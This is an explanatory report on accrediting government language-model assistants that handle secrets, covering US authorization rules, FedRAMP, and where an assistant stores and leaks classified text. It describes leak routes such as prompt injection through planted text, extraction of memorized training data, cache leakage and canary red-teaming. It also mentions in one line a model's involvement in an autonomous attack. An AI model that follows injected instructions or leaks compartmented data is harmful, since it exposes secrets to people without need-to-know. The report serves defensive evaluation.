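# Accrediting language model deployments that handle secrets

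## Background: what an accreditation decides and where a language model keeps secrets

Accreditation is a senior government official's decision to let a computer system run and to accept, in writing, the security risk that remains after its safeguards are in place. American agencies now call the result an authorization to operate (ATO), and the person who signs it is the authorizing official. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the security standards for most federal computers, defines both terms in its glossary in nearly the same way, as an official's decision to authorize a system and to "explicitly accept the risk" of running it. No federal system may go into service without that decision, according to a short guide to the procedure (NIST, 2021). The requirement covers payroll databases as well as classified networks.

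Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, fit this procedure badly. A conventional database keeps a record in a known place and returns it to people on a list, whereas a language model can memorize parts of its training text, blend a dozen documents into one paragraph, and act on instructions that a stranger hid in one of them. The official still has to sign, and is under growing pressure to do so quickly. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported a presidential directive that also called for deeper partnerships with AI companies.

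### Secrets and who may read them

Information is classified if its release would harm national security and an authorized official has marked it accordingly. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe that damage, and if there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies.

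To read classified information, a person needs a favorable eligibility decision (commonly called a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. Need-to-know is a separate judgment that the person requires that particular information for an authorized government task. A clearance therefore sets the highest level of information a person may read, but doesn't grant access to everything at that level. For example, an analyst with a Secret clearance who studies shipping in one ocean is not entitled to read a Secret file about radar in another.

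Two definitions in the White House order matter for language models, though they weren't written with them in mind. "Information" means any knowledge that a person can communicate, whatever its physical form, so it is hard to exclude a file of model weights that can produce a Secret paragraph on request. "Access" means "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge", so a person arguably has access to a secret if the assistant would reveal it when asked, even if the person never asks.

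A compartment is a subdivision of classified information open only to people specifically admitted to it, whatever their clearance. The order regulates a similar arrangement, the special access program, which only a few senior officials may create. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its classification level are not enough to protect it. They must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small.

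Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is separate from the classification levels, though it is easy to mistake for a fourth level below Confidential. The federal regulation, the eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), defines it as information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect, but that does not meet the test for classification. Taxpayer records are one example. Nobody needs a clearance to read CUI; the usual test is whether sharing it serves a lawful government purpose. Before the CUI program began, each agency invented its own markings, and different agencies could handle the same kind of record differently. The National Archives now runs the program through its Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which also oversees classification.

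Under the order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Anyone who paraphrases classified material, or generates it "in new form", must carry the original markings over to the new text. A language model working for an analyst mostly combines and paraphrases, but the order is written as if a named person does the marking.

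### One official, one system, one use

An accreditation applies to a particular combination of machines, data, users and purpose, whereas a safety certificate, such as a safe's fire rating, applies to every unit of the same design. Two agencies that install the same language model therefore need separate decisions, and their officials could properly reach opposite ones because one agency has a more urgent mission or more dangerous files. When a vendor calls a model "accredited", it is useful to ask which system was accredited, for what data, and by whom.

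NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, the main federal guide to the process, gives the reasoning behind this. The authorizing official weighs security against what the organization needs to get done, and can refuse to authorize the system. Some residual risk always remains. Only the authorizing official may accept it, and the official cannot delegate that duty. The decision also carries terms and conditions and usually an expiry date. The system's owner cannot authorize it, because NIST treats that as a conflict of interest.

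ISOO (2026) explicitly prohibited agency staff from entering classified information or CUI into any AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to environments that lack accreditation for such information. The notice opens by saying that agencies often adopt AI faster than anyone can write guidance for it. It leaves the harder question of how an official should judge an AI system inside the accredited environment to discussion among the agency's information, security and classification staff.

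### How a language model answers a question

A language model in government use rarely works alone. Ordinary software surrounds it, and that software handles much of the traffic in secrets. A typical answer goes like this:

1. An analyst types a question. The software converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares that list with similar lists, made in advance, for every passage in a document collection.
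2. The software copies the closest passages into the model's context, which is all the text the model is given for one answer. The context also holds the operator's standing instructions and the conversation so far. This finding and copying is retrieval.
3. The model splits the context into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a long series of calculations with its weights, the numbers that training fixed. The result is a probability for every token that could come next.
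4. The software picks one token, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.
5. The software displays the answer and writes an entry in a log.

A model's weights do not change while it answers questions, so it does not learn a secret when someone types one in. It may learn the secret later if the operator saves the conversation and uses it for fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen data.

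Step 3 creates the security difficulty because every token in the answer can draw on every passage in the context at once. The model has no internal barrier between passages from different documents, or between the operator's instructions and a sentence in a retrieved file. A label on a passage is just more text, and nothing in the calculation ensures that it stays with the passage's content when that content appears in the answer.

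ISOO has given agencies a definition of a "closed" AI system that only partly fits language models. Such a system does not change after deployment unless someone deliberately changes it, and it gives consistent output for identical input. A language model with frozen weights meets the first condition but usually fails the second, because of the element of chance in step 4. If the document collection grows every morning, the same question may also bring back different passages by the afternoon. The label "closed" in an accreditation file therefore describes little beyond the weights.

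### Where a secret can sit, and how it gets out

A secret can be in any of five places in such a system, and they differ in how long they keep it.

| Place | What it holds | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whatever the model memorized from its training text | Until someone replaces the model |
| Context | The question, the retrieved passages, the conversation | One answer or one conversation |
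| Document index | Copies of passages and the number lists that represent them | Until someone removes the document and its entries |
| Caches | Half-finished calculations or whole answers, saved for speed | Seconds to days, depending on settings |
| Logs | A record of questions and what the system did with them | Months or years |

An administrator can delete a file from the index but cannot delete a paragraph from the weights, because no single number stores it. All users of the model also share the same weights, whatever compartments they belong to.

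People tend to forget that caches can hold secrets, because caches exist only to save computing time and seldom appear on diagrams drawn for managers. Logs, by contrast, are in demand. *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, a January 2026 Federal News Network commentary by a contractor's director of innovation, recommends recording, for each query, who asked what, which model ran, what data it retrieved and which filters applied. Such a record helps investigators, but it puts traces of every sensitive question in one file. If the log also keeps the answers, it should carry the strictest label of anything the assistant has written.

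Secrets can leave a deployment in four ways. In extraction from weights, someone finds prompts that make the model reproduce memorized training text. In leakage between users, a shared component such as the index or a cache carries one person's information into another person's answer. In prompt injection, the model follows instructions contained in text it was given as data, such as a sentence planted in a captured email. Release through outputs needs no attacker and happens when an answer goes out under a label too low for its sources.

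The Federal News Network commentary describes how a leak can go unnoticed. A single system indexes documents at several classification levels, and retrieval picks a highly relevant one that the analyst is not allowed to read. The analyst sees only a summary of it, and no alarm goes off because nobody opened a forbidden file. The commentary is a vendor's opinion and reports no measurements, but the mechanism follows directly from the steps above. The commentary also argues that the infrastructure beneath an AI system needs much the same treatment as any other high-value system, and that the differences lie in the data layer.

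### An invented deployment

Numbers make these problems easier to handle, so a single example will supply them. It is invented, and its figures are round for convenience.

An agency wants to put an assistant on a Secret network for 2,000 analysts, all of whom hold Secret clearances. The assistant answers questions by retrieving documents from a collection of 100,000. Of those documents, 2,000 belong to a compartment, and only 200 of the analysts may read them.

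Some arithmetic shows the shape of the problem. There are 200 million possible pairings of an analyst with a document. The forbidden ones are the 1,800 outsiders times the 2,000 compartment documents, which is 3.6 million pairings, or 1.8% of the total. That sounds like a small exception. But an answer draws on several passages at a time. Suppose the assistant retrieved ten passages at random, with no filter and with every document equally likely to supply each one. The chance that at least one came from the compartment would be

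$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

so roughly one answer in five or six to an outsider would have compartment material behind it.

Real retrieval isn't random, because it depends on what the analyst asks. An analyst who asks about subjects far from the compartment's would almost never retrieve anything from it, while one who works on a closely related subject, and is therefore best placed to understand what leaks, might do so with nearly every question. An average over all 2,000 analysts would hide this difference.

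The agency in the example should tag every passage with its compartment and have the software discard passages the user may not see before the model receives them, roughly as the Federal News Network commentary recommends. But a filter on the index doesn't remove compartment text that fine-tuning has already put in the weights, or stop a cache from saving an answer for an analyst admitted to the compartment and then serving it to someone who is not. The authorizing official therefore has to ask separately about each place where the system keeps secrets.

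### What makes an accreditation credible

In a draft of an earlier edition of its framework, NIST described the file given to the authorizing official as the information needed for a "credible, risk-based decision". For a system that includes a language model, "credible" needs a stricter meaning. A credible accreditation rests on claims specific enough to be false, evidence that could have disproved them, and a named person who bears the remaining risk.

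The claim "the assistant enforces need-to-know" is so vague that almost nothing that happens on the network could refute it. A single bad answer would refute the more specific claim that no answer to any of the 1,800 analysts outside the compartment contains information from the compartment's 2,000 documents.

Evidence for accreditation should come from tests that could reveal a leak. Testers could plant canaries, which are made-up secrets, in compartment documents, log in with the account of an analyst outside the compartment, and try hard to make the canaries appear. A vendor's letter of assurance can't reveal a leak of those documents, and neither can a demonstration on a copy of the system that doesn't contain them.

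A system can satisfy every specific claim on the list and still leak secrets by a route that nobody wrote down. For example, the canary test catches a made-up code name repeated word for word, but it may miss a faithful paraphrase of the paragraph around it. Vaguer claims would only make such gaps harder to see. Because claims and evidence can't cover every route, the definition of accreditation includes a named person who looks at what the tests could not reach, decides whether the mission justifies the risk, and answers for the result. That person can knowingly accept only the risks that somebody has described. If the file never mentions the cache, the official who signs it accepts the cache's risks without knowing about them.

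## How a system is authorized today

The authorizing official who signs for a system usually knows it only through its file. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of the procedure written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, reports that one official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff. The file's contents follow a fixed sequence that NIST developed for ordinary software.

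### Seven steps and what each leaves behind

NIST's Risk Management Framework, also known by its publication number, SP 800-37, has seven steps. The invented assistant would go through them like this:

1. Prepare. The agency names the people responsible, decides how much risk it will tolerate, and draws the system's boundary. It also lists the controls that the assistant can inherit from the network it runs on. A control is a single safeguard, either technical (an account locks after several wrong passwords) or administrative (staff take a yearly course).
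2. Categorize. The system's owner rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, each as low, moderate or high. The product is a written category and a description of the system. For the assistant, confidentiality would rate high. Availability might rate low, since an outage would only send the analysts back to ordinary search.
3. Select. The owner takes a starting set of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of more than 1,000, and adds or drops some to suit the system. The product is the security plan, which lists every chosen control and how the system will meet it.
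4. Implement. Engineers put the controls in place and correct the plan to match what they actually built.
5. Assess. Assessors who did not build the system check each control by reading documents, interviewing staff and running tests. They write an assessment report, and the owner turns the failures into a list of open weaknesses with a date for fixing each (the "plan of action and milestones").
6. Authorize. The official reads the plan, the report and the list of weaknesses, and signs a decision to allow or refuse operation.
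7. Monitor. The agency keeps checking the controls, and tells the official about changes, for as long as the system runs.

Much of this work is the same for a language model, because the model runs on servers that need patches, accounts, locked doors and backups like any others. Agencies rarely do that part from scratch. According to Carroll, an application built for an already authorized platform can inherit more than 80% of its required controls. If an assistant needed 400 controls, for example, it would inherit more than 320, and its own team would have to satisfy the rest. The inherited controls mostly concern the data center, so an assessor who confirms them learns very little about the assistant.

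A few of the remaining controls cover places where a language model leaks, if the assessor reads them broadly. SP 800-53 has a control against unintended transfer of information through shared system resources. NIST wrote it with memory and disks in mind, but a cache of saved answers is a shared resource too. Other controls fit worse. One requires the system to check that its inputs are valid, but a hostile instruction inside a captured email can pass because it is valid English. Another requires staff to remove spilled information from the contaminated system, but nobody can remove it from a model's weights.

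### Classified systems and the cloud levels

An ordinary federal system takes the highest of its three ratings as its overall level. National security systems, which include every system that handles classified information, follow CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the interagency Committee on National Security Systems. CNSSI 1253 draws on the same SP 800-53 catalog but keeps the three ratings separate, so the assistant could have strict confidentiality controls and light availability controls. The committee also publishes overlays, ready-made sets of changes to the catalog for one kind of system or data, including one for classified information.

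Intelligence agencies work under Intelligence Community Directive 503, which applies similar risk management under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence. Carroll notes that a military system holding sensitive compartmented information, the intelligence agencies' main family of compartments, needs a second authorization from the intelligence side. This can double the work. If the compartment in the invented example belonged to that family, a second official with a second set of expectations would also have to authorize the system.

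When the system runs in a commercial cloud, the Defense Department adds a scale of impact levels for the cloud service. Four levels remain in use, because the department merged levels 1 and 3 into neighboring levels.

| Impact level | What the cloud service may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and unclassified information that needs little protection |
| 4 | CUI |
| 5 | CUI that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems |
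| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

The line between levels 4 and 5 is less clear than the table suggests. It depends on whether the system counts as a national security system, and Carroll found that some guidance lets commanders decide this by how important they think their own mission is. Many programs choose level 5 for development systems that may not need it, because moving up midway is more disruptive than starting there. The invented assistant would need level 6 if the agency rented a commercial cloud. All four levels rate the hosting environment, so none of them prevents a model from repeating one user's secret to another.

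### FedRAMP 20x

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses commercial cloud services once, so that every agency can reuse the result. It covers only unclassified information. A FedRAMP certification does not replace an agency's own authorization, a distinction that *The FedRAMP 2026 Consolidated Rules*, a guide from the compliance firm A-LIGN, treats as central to the program's new vocabulary. FedRAMP called its approvals "authorizations" until May 2026, when it switched to "certification" and replaced its low, moderate and high levels with classes A to D.

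FedRAMP offers two routes to a certificate. The older one, Rev5, is built on the control catalog. Its 2023 baselines held 156, 323 and 410 controls for the three levels, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*. Providers traditionally described in prose how they met these controls. The newer route, 20x, left its pilot stage in June 2026, when FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced its general availability. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

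Under 20x, a provider shows that certain outcomes hold and continue to hold. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 of these outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, under ten themes. One requires the provider to use and keep reviewing access measures "to ensure each user or device can only access the resources they need". This requirement takes the place of about 50 entries in the SP 800-53 catalog. Providers can draw evidence from the running system day by day, rather than from a document that may go out of date.

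| Class | Older level | 20x certifications in early November 2026 | AI products among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (entry level) | Seven | None reported |
| B | Low | 12, all from the pilot | Gemini for Government |
| C | Moderate | One under the full rules, and more than a dozen from the pilot | Perplexity (full), ChatGPT (pilot) |
| D | High | None | None |

The counts come from Will (2026), *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*. Perplexity, an AI search company, was the first company to get a full Class C certification. Anthropic was among nearly 100 applicants still in the process. The empty Class D row covers only 20x, and a service can still reach Class D through Rev5.

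That row will probably stay empty for some time. In October 2026 FedRAMP proposed rules for a Class D pilot, and comments closed on November 19. According to Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open*, the proposal would require a service to hold a Class C certification for at least six months without corrective action, with some exemptions. Under that rule, Perplexity could not qualify before about the end of April 2027. FedRAMP expects few commercial services to pay for the extra assurance, since Class D will require things that only governments want.

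None of the 46 indicators concerns what a model does with text, although the method would allow one that does. For example, "the service never returns one customer's text to another" is an outcome like the others on the list, and a provider could test it every night with canaries. The closest existing indicator deals with removing data, for instance after a customer spills information into the service. It requires the provider to delete that data promptly on request, "including from backups if appropriate", but does not mention models that the provider may have trained on the data in the meantime.

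The certificate also applies to a service, and the model inside the service can change. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached federal users in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP approval. One of the new models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack a few weeks earlier. An agency that relied on the certificate should check whether the evidence behind it came from the model its staff now use.

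### Language models that already have authorizations

The fullest public account of an authorization is for NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot that let personnel question a language model on the military's unclassified network, with retrieval from documents they uploaded. According to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), its authorization rested on CNSSI 1253, SP 800-53 and an Air Force instruction, and covered impact level 5. Independent assessors checked the system against those controls and a list of Pentagon technical guides. The FAQ also reports that a certified Defense Department red team (testers who play the attacker) ran extensive tests on the infrastructure and the models.

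The FAQ contains nothing about what the red team tried or found. It classes the architecture and accreditation details as CUI, so the public cannot see them. On leakage between users, it describes encryption, access controls and private workspaces, which are sound measures for stored files. It bars users from entering classified data, export-controlled data, health records and personally identifiable information, although level 5 exists to protect sensitive data. It also warns that combining data in such a tool can make it more sensitive, or even classified by compilation, and leaves users to notice when that happens. Both safeguards depend on the tool's 2,000 or 200,000 users reading the terms of use.

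The second case, eJARVIS, is narrower. Via Science, a private company, built it to answer questions about energy and utilities at air bases. The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force advances secure AI capabilities with IL5 approval for VIA’s eJARVIS* reports that it received a level 4 authorization in May 2024 and a level 5 authorization later. According to the release, the design reduces how much data the language model receives and keeps a chain of custody for data, prompts and responses. The first feature is worth looking for in any accreditation, since a model cannot leak data it never receives. The release does not describe how anyone checked either feature.

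ChatGPT Mil, the third case, is by far the largest. It went live on August 31, 2026 on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools, which serves more than three million people. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that Google's Gemini had been there since December 2025 with level 5 clearance. A version of Grok joined on the same day as ChatGPT. The Air Force had scheduled NIPRGPT to shut down on December 31, 2025 to make way for the portal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

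On accreditation, the official announcement from the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, says only that ChatGPT Mil is accredited for CUI at level 5. According to news reports, work on the version began in February, and OpenAI had hoped to deploy it in early July. In Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defense official said that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. OpenAI said in February that data would stay inside the government environment and would not train its public models, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military*. Keeping the data out of training addresses one way a secret could enter the weights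 of a model that outsiders use.

Anthropic's Claude was also due to join GenAI.mil, but it is missing for reasons unrelated to any security assessment. Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon refused, then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and that a federal judge ruled the designation illegal in August 2026. The list of models on the portal is therefore not a ranking of their security.

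In all three cases, the public documents show that officials signed off, at what level, and (for NIPRGPT) under which rules. They also show that someone attacked two of the systems before or during use. They don't give any results for extraction from weights, prompt injection or leakage through a shared component. Agencies have decent reasons to withhold some results, because a list of attacks that nearly worked would help an attacker. But an agency could publish its test methods, including how many canaries it planted and how long testers tried to extract them, without helping anyone steal a document. For now, the next authorizing official can copy the decision but has no way to learn the reasoning behind it.

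All three cases concern unclassified information, so none is a precedent for the invented assistant's Secret documents, let alone its compartment.

### Rules written for AI

NIST addresses the mismatch between its catalog and AI with a set of overlays, originally called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. On September 29, 2026, an executive order directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", and NIST renamed the project accordingly on October 20. It did not change earlier documents, so the project now appears under two names.

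NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes separate overlays for language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an AI system's security depends heavily on the ordinary infrastructure under it, so agencies can keep the catalog they know and adjust it. This approach is reasonable for the 80 controls left to the assistant's own team. For example, an overlay could state that the control on shared resources applies to answer caches and document indexes, so that each assessor doesn't have to work that out.

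So far NIST lists two releases, a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems such as credit scoring) from January 2026. The overlay for language-model assistants, the one an accreditor of the invented system would want, is still only planned.

The Defense Department moved faster, and in 2025 its chief information officer published an *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* for programs that must take an AI system through the existing framework. The guide explains how to adapt the work to an AI system's life cycle, including stages that ordinary software lacks, such as training a model on data. It helps a willing official ask better questions, but it doesn't create a separate approval for AI, and the program and the official still choose the controls.

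Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the yearly law that sets defense policy, directs the department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires and to build it into its contracting rules. The framework is to cover dangers such as tampering with training data and theft of models, and it applies mainly to the companies that develop, deploy or host the models. An authorizing official would benefit indirectly, because a contract could require the vendor to hand over evidence about training data that the official cannot collect alone. The framework does not cover whether a particular assistant respects need-to-know inside a particular agency.

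### Speed, and the charge of theater

Most pressure for change has come from people who think authorization takes too long. In 2025 Katie Arrington, then the Defense Department's acting chief information officer, called authorizations to operate "stupid" and "archaic" and promised to blow them up. She made a better argument when she complained that an authorization captures a system at one moment, while software changes with every patch.

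The department's replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, came out in September 2025. It organizes security work into five phases of a system's life (design, build, test, onboarding and operations) and rests on ten principles, including automation, continuous monitoring, a short list of critical controls instead of one long checklist, inheritance from shared services, and reciprocity (accepting another office's assessment). Carroll considers it the most comprehensive reform so far but too new to evaluate. Its benefits look strongest for cloud applications that fit into existing platforms. An off-the-shelf chat service on an approved cloud is that kind of application, so language models may be among the first systems to be authorized quickly.

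Nobody knows how slow the process is now. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline approval times and found none for the whole process or any stage of it. Estimates conflict partly because a program manager counts from the contract award, while an authorizing official counts from the day a complete package arrives. The study therefore relies on government documents, testimony, press reports and conversations with practitioners, and follows an imagined manager who is trying to field a commercial drone swarm. The closest thing to a measurement is a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which timelines ran as long as 36 months and more than half the projects lost time waiting for credentials or portal access. The 36-month figure is a maximum, and no average is given.

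From this evidence Carroll concludes that new vendors lose most of their time in the first half of the process, before anyone looks at their security. They must find an official with the right authority and some spare capacity, then learn that official's requirements, which can differ from another office's and may be behind a login they don't have. Some vendors look for a lenient official. Officials have an incentive to delay, since they may take the blame for a breach but face no penalty for a late approval. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for authorization.

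Carroll's harsher criticism is that much of the assessment is "compliance theater", meaning that checklists are completed without anyone identifying the risks or understanding them in the context of the mission. An assessor needs to understand attack techniques, software, the mission, and the framework's own paperwork, and one person rarely understands them all. Some assessors still ask cloud services for documents about physical hardware. The skills gap is wider with AI. In the drone-swarm story, an assessor with one or two weeks and no experience of AI asks for evidence that cannot be produced for that kind of model, and the engineers improvise translations. The story is an illustration, and Carroll doesn't count how often this happens. It is still plausible for a language model, because there is no good way to diagram which component enforces which permission within the model itself.

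Carroll makes five proposals:

- Publish the critical controls and which officials have authority over what.
- Require compliance documents in a machine-readable format that NIST has already developed.
- Budget for AI red teams that attack each system continuously throughout its life.
- Try out AI agents that fetch other offices' assessments and feed them to those red teams.
- Make reciprocity automatic for defined classes of system, with a "no list" for exceptions such as nuclear command and control.

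Carroll acknowledges that an agent able to read every agency's list of weaknesses would be a prime target, and so would test the idea first on low-impact unclassified systems and never connect it to nuclear command systems. Carroll also warns that red-team tools can be wrong, that people may trust them too readily or stop thinking for themselves, and that the tools need guardrails so that they don't harm the systems they test. However, Carroll argues that the present system already carries comparable, unacknowledged risks.

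The first three proposals would help an accreditor of language models. Continuous attack suits a system whose answers vary from one run to the next, though an automated red team needs to know which answers would count as a leak. The fifth proposal, automatic reciprocity, is harder to accept because a valid authorization from one office would let a system be used across the services, with documents and users that the first office never assessed. Suppose the invented agency tests its filter thoroughly, and a second unit then installs the same assistant over a collection whose compartment tags are incomplete. The model is identical, but the earlier tests provide almost no evidence about the new index. Carroll accepts that a new context can make an old assessment obsolete, and relies on the red teams to notice after fielding. Yet the study rejects a more radical proposal, to skip assessment and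 fine vendors afterwards, because no penalty can undo a compromise of sensitive data. The same objection applies to a compartment leak that a red team finds in the second week after fielding.

Congress responded to the delay in Section 1521 of the same fiscal 2026 act, which requires department-wide timelines, appeals and written justification when an authorization stalls, and reports to Congress twice a year. Those reports might supply the missing baseline. The section and the presidential directive that DiMolfetta reported both give officials a reason to sign sooner, but the guidance on what to look for in a language model is still unfinished.

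### Britain and Australia

Two close allies, Britain and Australia, divide the work differently. Britain's Ministry of Defence began replacing accreditation in 2023 with an approach it calls Secure by Design. The team that delivers a system and the senior official responsible for the program now own its security risk from first design to disposal, and no accreditor approves the finished system. Security work starts earlier, but the project loses an outsider who could reject the system, which matters when the project's own staff don't understand how a model leaks information. Australia has kept the formal decision and handed much of the checking to licensed outsiders. Its Infosec Registered Assessors Program, under the Australian Signals Directorate, endorses private assessors who examine a system against the government's security manual and report what they find. An authorizing officer, not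 the assessor, decides whether to approve the system, and that officer usually works in the agency that will use it. For Top Secret systems, the directorate supplies the assessors and makes the decision itself.

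## Drawing the boundary and listing where the secrets go

An authorizing official signs for a system, so somebody first has to decide which machines, programs and files fall within its authorization boundary. NIST's glossary entry *information system boundary* defines this as all the components that an official is to authorize, excluding separately authorized systems that connect to them. Everything inside the boundary is assessed under this official's signature, while anything outside is either another official's responsibility or has nobody responsible for it.

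Agencies have a good deal of freedom in drawing the boundary. Rise8's *Policy*, a guide from a government software contractor, quotes the rule of thumb in SP 800-37 that the elements inside a boundary are "generally under the same direct management". This rule is hard to apply to a language model service, because the agency may own the documents while a cloud company runs the servers and another company supplies the model weights.

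The Defense Department's tailoring guide for AI (DoD, 2025) requires an ATO for the "infrastructure layer", roughly the servers and supporting software, but not for the model. The model gets a separate cybersecurity assessment, and the results go into the infrastructure's authorization file along with records of where the model came from and how it has changed. Adding a model to an approved system typically needs no new authorization, though the authorizing official can require one. Any link to a system outside the boundary needs a written agreement about what the two systems may do.

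This works well enough when the agency replaces one finished model with a newer one. It is riskier after fine-tuning. If the invented agency trained its model on the compartment's 2,000 documents, the weights would store compartment information, and installing them would change who can reach that information even though the servers stayed the same. DoD calls for a new authorization when the risk changes, but that depends on someone noticing the change.

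FedRAMP no longer uses boundary drawings for the commercial services it certifies. Its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include every resource that is likely to handle federal customer data or affect that data's security, document how information flows, and justify its use of other companies' components. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) requires existing Rev5 services to switch by their first annual assessment after the start of 2027. The new test suits language models because a cache that handles customer data falls within the scope even if nobody drew it on a diagram.

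For the invented assistant, a sensible boundary includes the chat application, the retrieval software and its index, the model server with its weights, the caches, the tools, the saved conversations and the log. Three connected systems stay outside under their own authorizations: the network's login service, the original document collection, and the security operations center that monitors the whole network. A boundary around only the model server would leave out most of the places where text is stored, and one around the entire Secret network would include thousands of unrelated components.

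### One question, from login to review

Suppose an analyst who belongs to the compartment asks the assistant which ports a freighter has visited since March. The retrieval software finds ten passages, two of them from compartment documents. The table shows the question's path through the system. The deployment and its retention periods are invented.

| Stop | What the system stores | How long | Who can read it |
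|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Name, time, group memberships | One year | Network administrators |
| Retrieval | The question, its number list, which passages matched | 30 days | Search administrators |
| Context | Standing instructions, question, ten passages | Until the answer is complete, unless a debugging trace saves a copy | Developers, if tracing is on |
| Model | Half-finished calculations | Seconds to hours | Server administrators |
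| Tools | Search terms, code, temporary files | Up to a week | Owners of any system the tool calls |
| Answer | The text, in a saved conversation | Until the analyst deletes it | The analyst and application administrators |
| Answer cache | The question and the whole answer | One day | Anyone who asks a similar question, if the cache ignores compartments |
| Log | Question, passage identifiers, answer | One year | Auditors and log administrators |
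| Monitoring feed | A copy of the log entry | 90 days | Staff of the security operations center |
| Human review | Flagged questions and answers | Until the reviewer closes the case | Reviewers |

The analyst was entitled to read everything in the answer, so the retrieval filter worked. Most of the people in the right-hand column never went through that filter. They hold Secret clearances but were never admitted to the compartment. The White House's definition of access includes the opportunity to learn a secret, even if the person never reads it. If 15 administrators and watch officers can open the log, up to 215 people therefore have access to the compartment, regardless of how many are on its roster.

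The log also grows quickly. Suppose the 200 analysts in the compartment each ask ten questions on each of 250 working days, and half of the answers draw on compartment documents. After a year the log contains

$$200 \times 10 \times 250 \times 0.5 = 250{,}000$$

entries with compartment material in them, spread across a file that people set up to catch misuse. The collection itself has only 2,000 compartment documents.

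The tools row is easy to underrate because a query can itself reveal a secret. To answer the question about the freighter, the assistant might query a ship-tracking database that another office runs on the same network. The query contains no compartment text, but it tells that office's administrators which ship interests the compartment. An inventory should therefore list what the system sends out as well as what it keeps.

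### What ordinary inventories leave out

Most agencies keep lists of servers and software packages, which were enough for older systems. Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain*, advice for Defense Department software teams, recommends adding to these lists the models in use, their weights and versions, and documentation for training and fine-tuning datasets. The expanded list identifies the system's parts, but the accreditor also needs to know which secrets each part holds, and several hold more than their names suggest.

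Fine-tuned weights rarely exist as a single file. Training software saves intermediate versions every few hours in case of a crash, backup software copies those, and each server that runs the model has its own copy. All of these copies need the strictest label found on any training document, so someone must label the documents before training. Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) puts data labeling in the collection stage, before anyone builds a model. DoD includes weights, test results and the model's data in what an agency must destroy when it retires a system.

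Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent passages, need the same label as the passages because attackers can sometimes recover text from them, even though they look like harmless technical data. They are also small enough to copy easily. If the index cuts each document into 20 passages and stores 1,024 four-byte numbers for each passage, the embeddings for all 2,000 compartment documents take up about 160 megabytes.

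A prompt template, the text that the software puts before every question, can itself be secret. An administrator who adds "never discuss the northern radar project with users outside group 7" puts a mention of the project into the context of all 2,000 analysts' conversations. Developers often store templates with the program code, where the whole development team can read them.

Conversation memory saves facts about a user and adds them to later conversations. When an analyst leaves the compartment, an administrator removes them from the access list and the filter stops retrieving compartment passages for them, but the memory may still contain the assistant's summary of last month's work. Microsoft states in its documentation for the AI models it sells through Azure that the models store no prompts, but optional features around them save message history until the customer deletes it. A vendor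 can therefore truthfully call its model "stateless" even if the service stores conversations.

Agencies are least able to see the safety logs kept by the vendor. Microsoft's software looks for signs of misuse in customers' prompts and answers, and it may select a sample for review, usually by other AI models and by people where necessary. The human reviewers are Microsoft employees who retrieve individual records on secure workstations after a manager approves. Microsoft Q&A (2026) gives the retention period as up to 30 days, but it is an answer on the company's support forum, not a contract term. An analyst might routinely ask about smuggling nerve agents, but the detection software could easily flag the question, so the most sensitive questions may be the most likely to be read by someone outside the agency.

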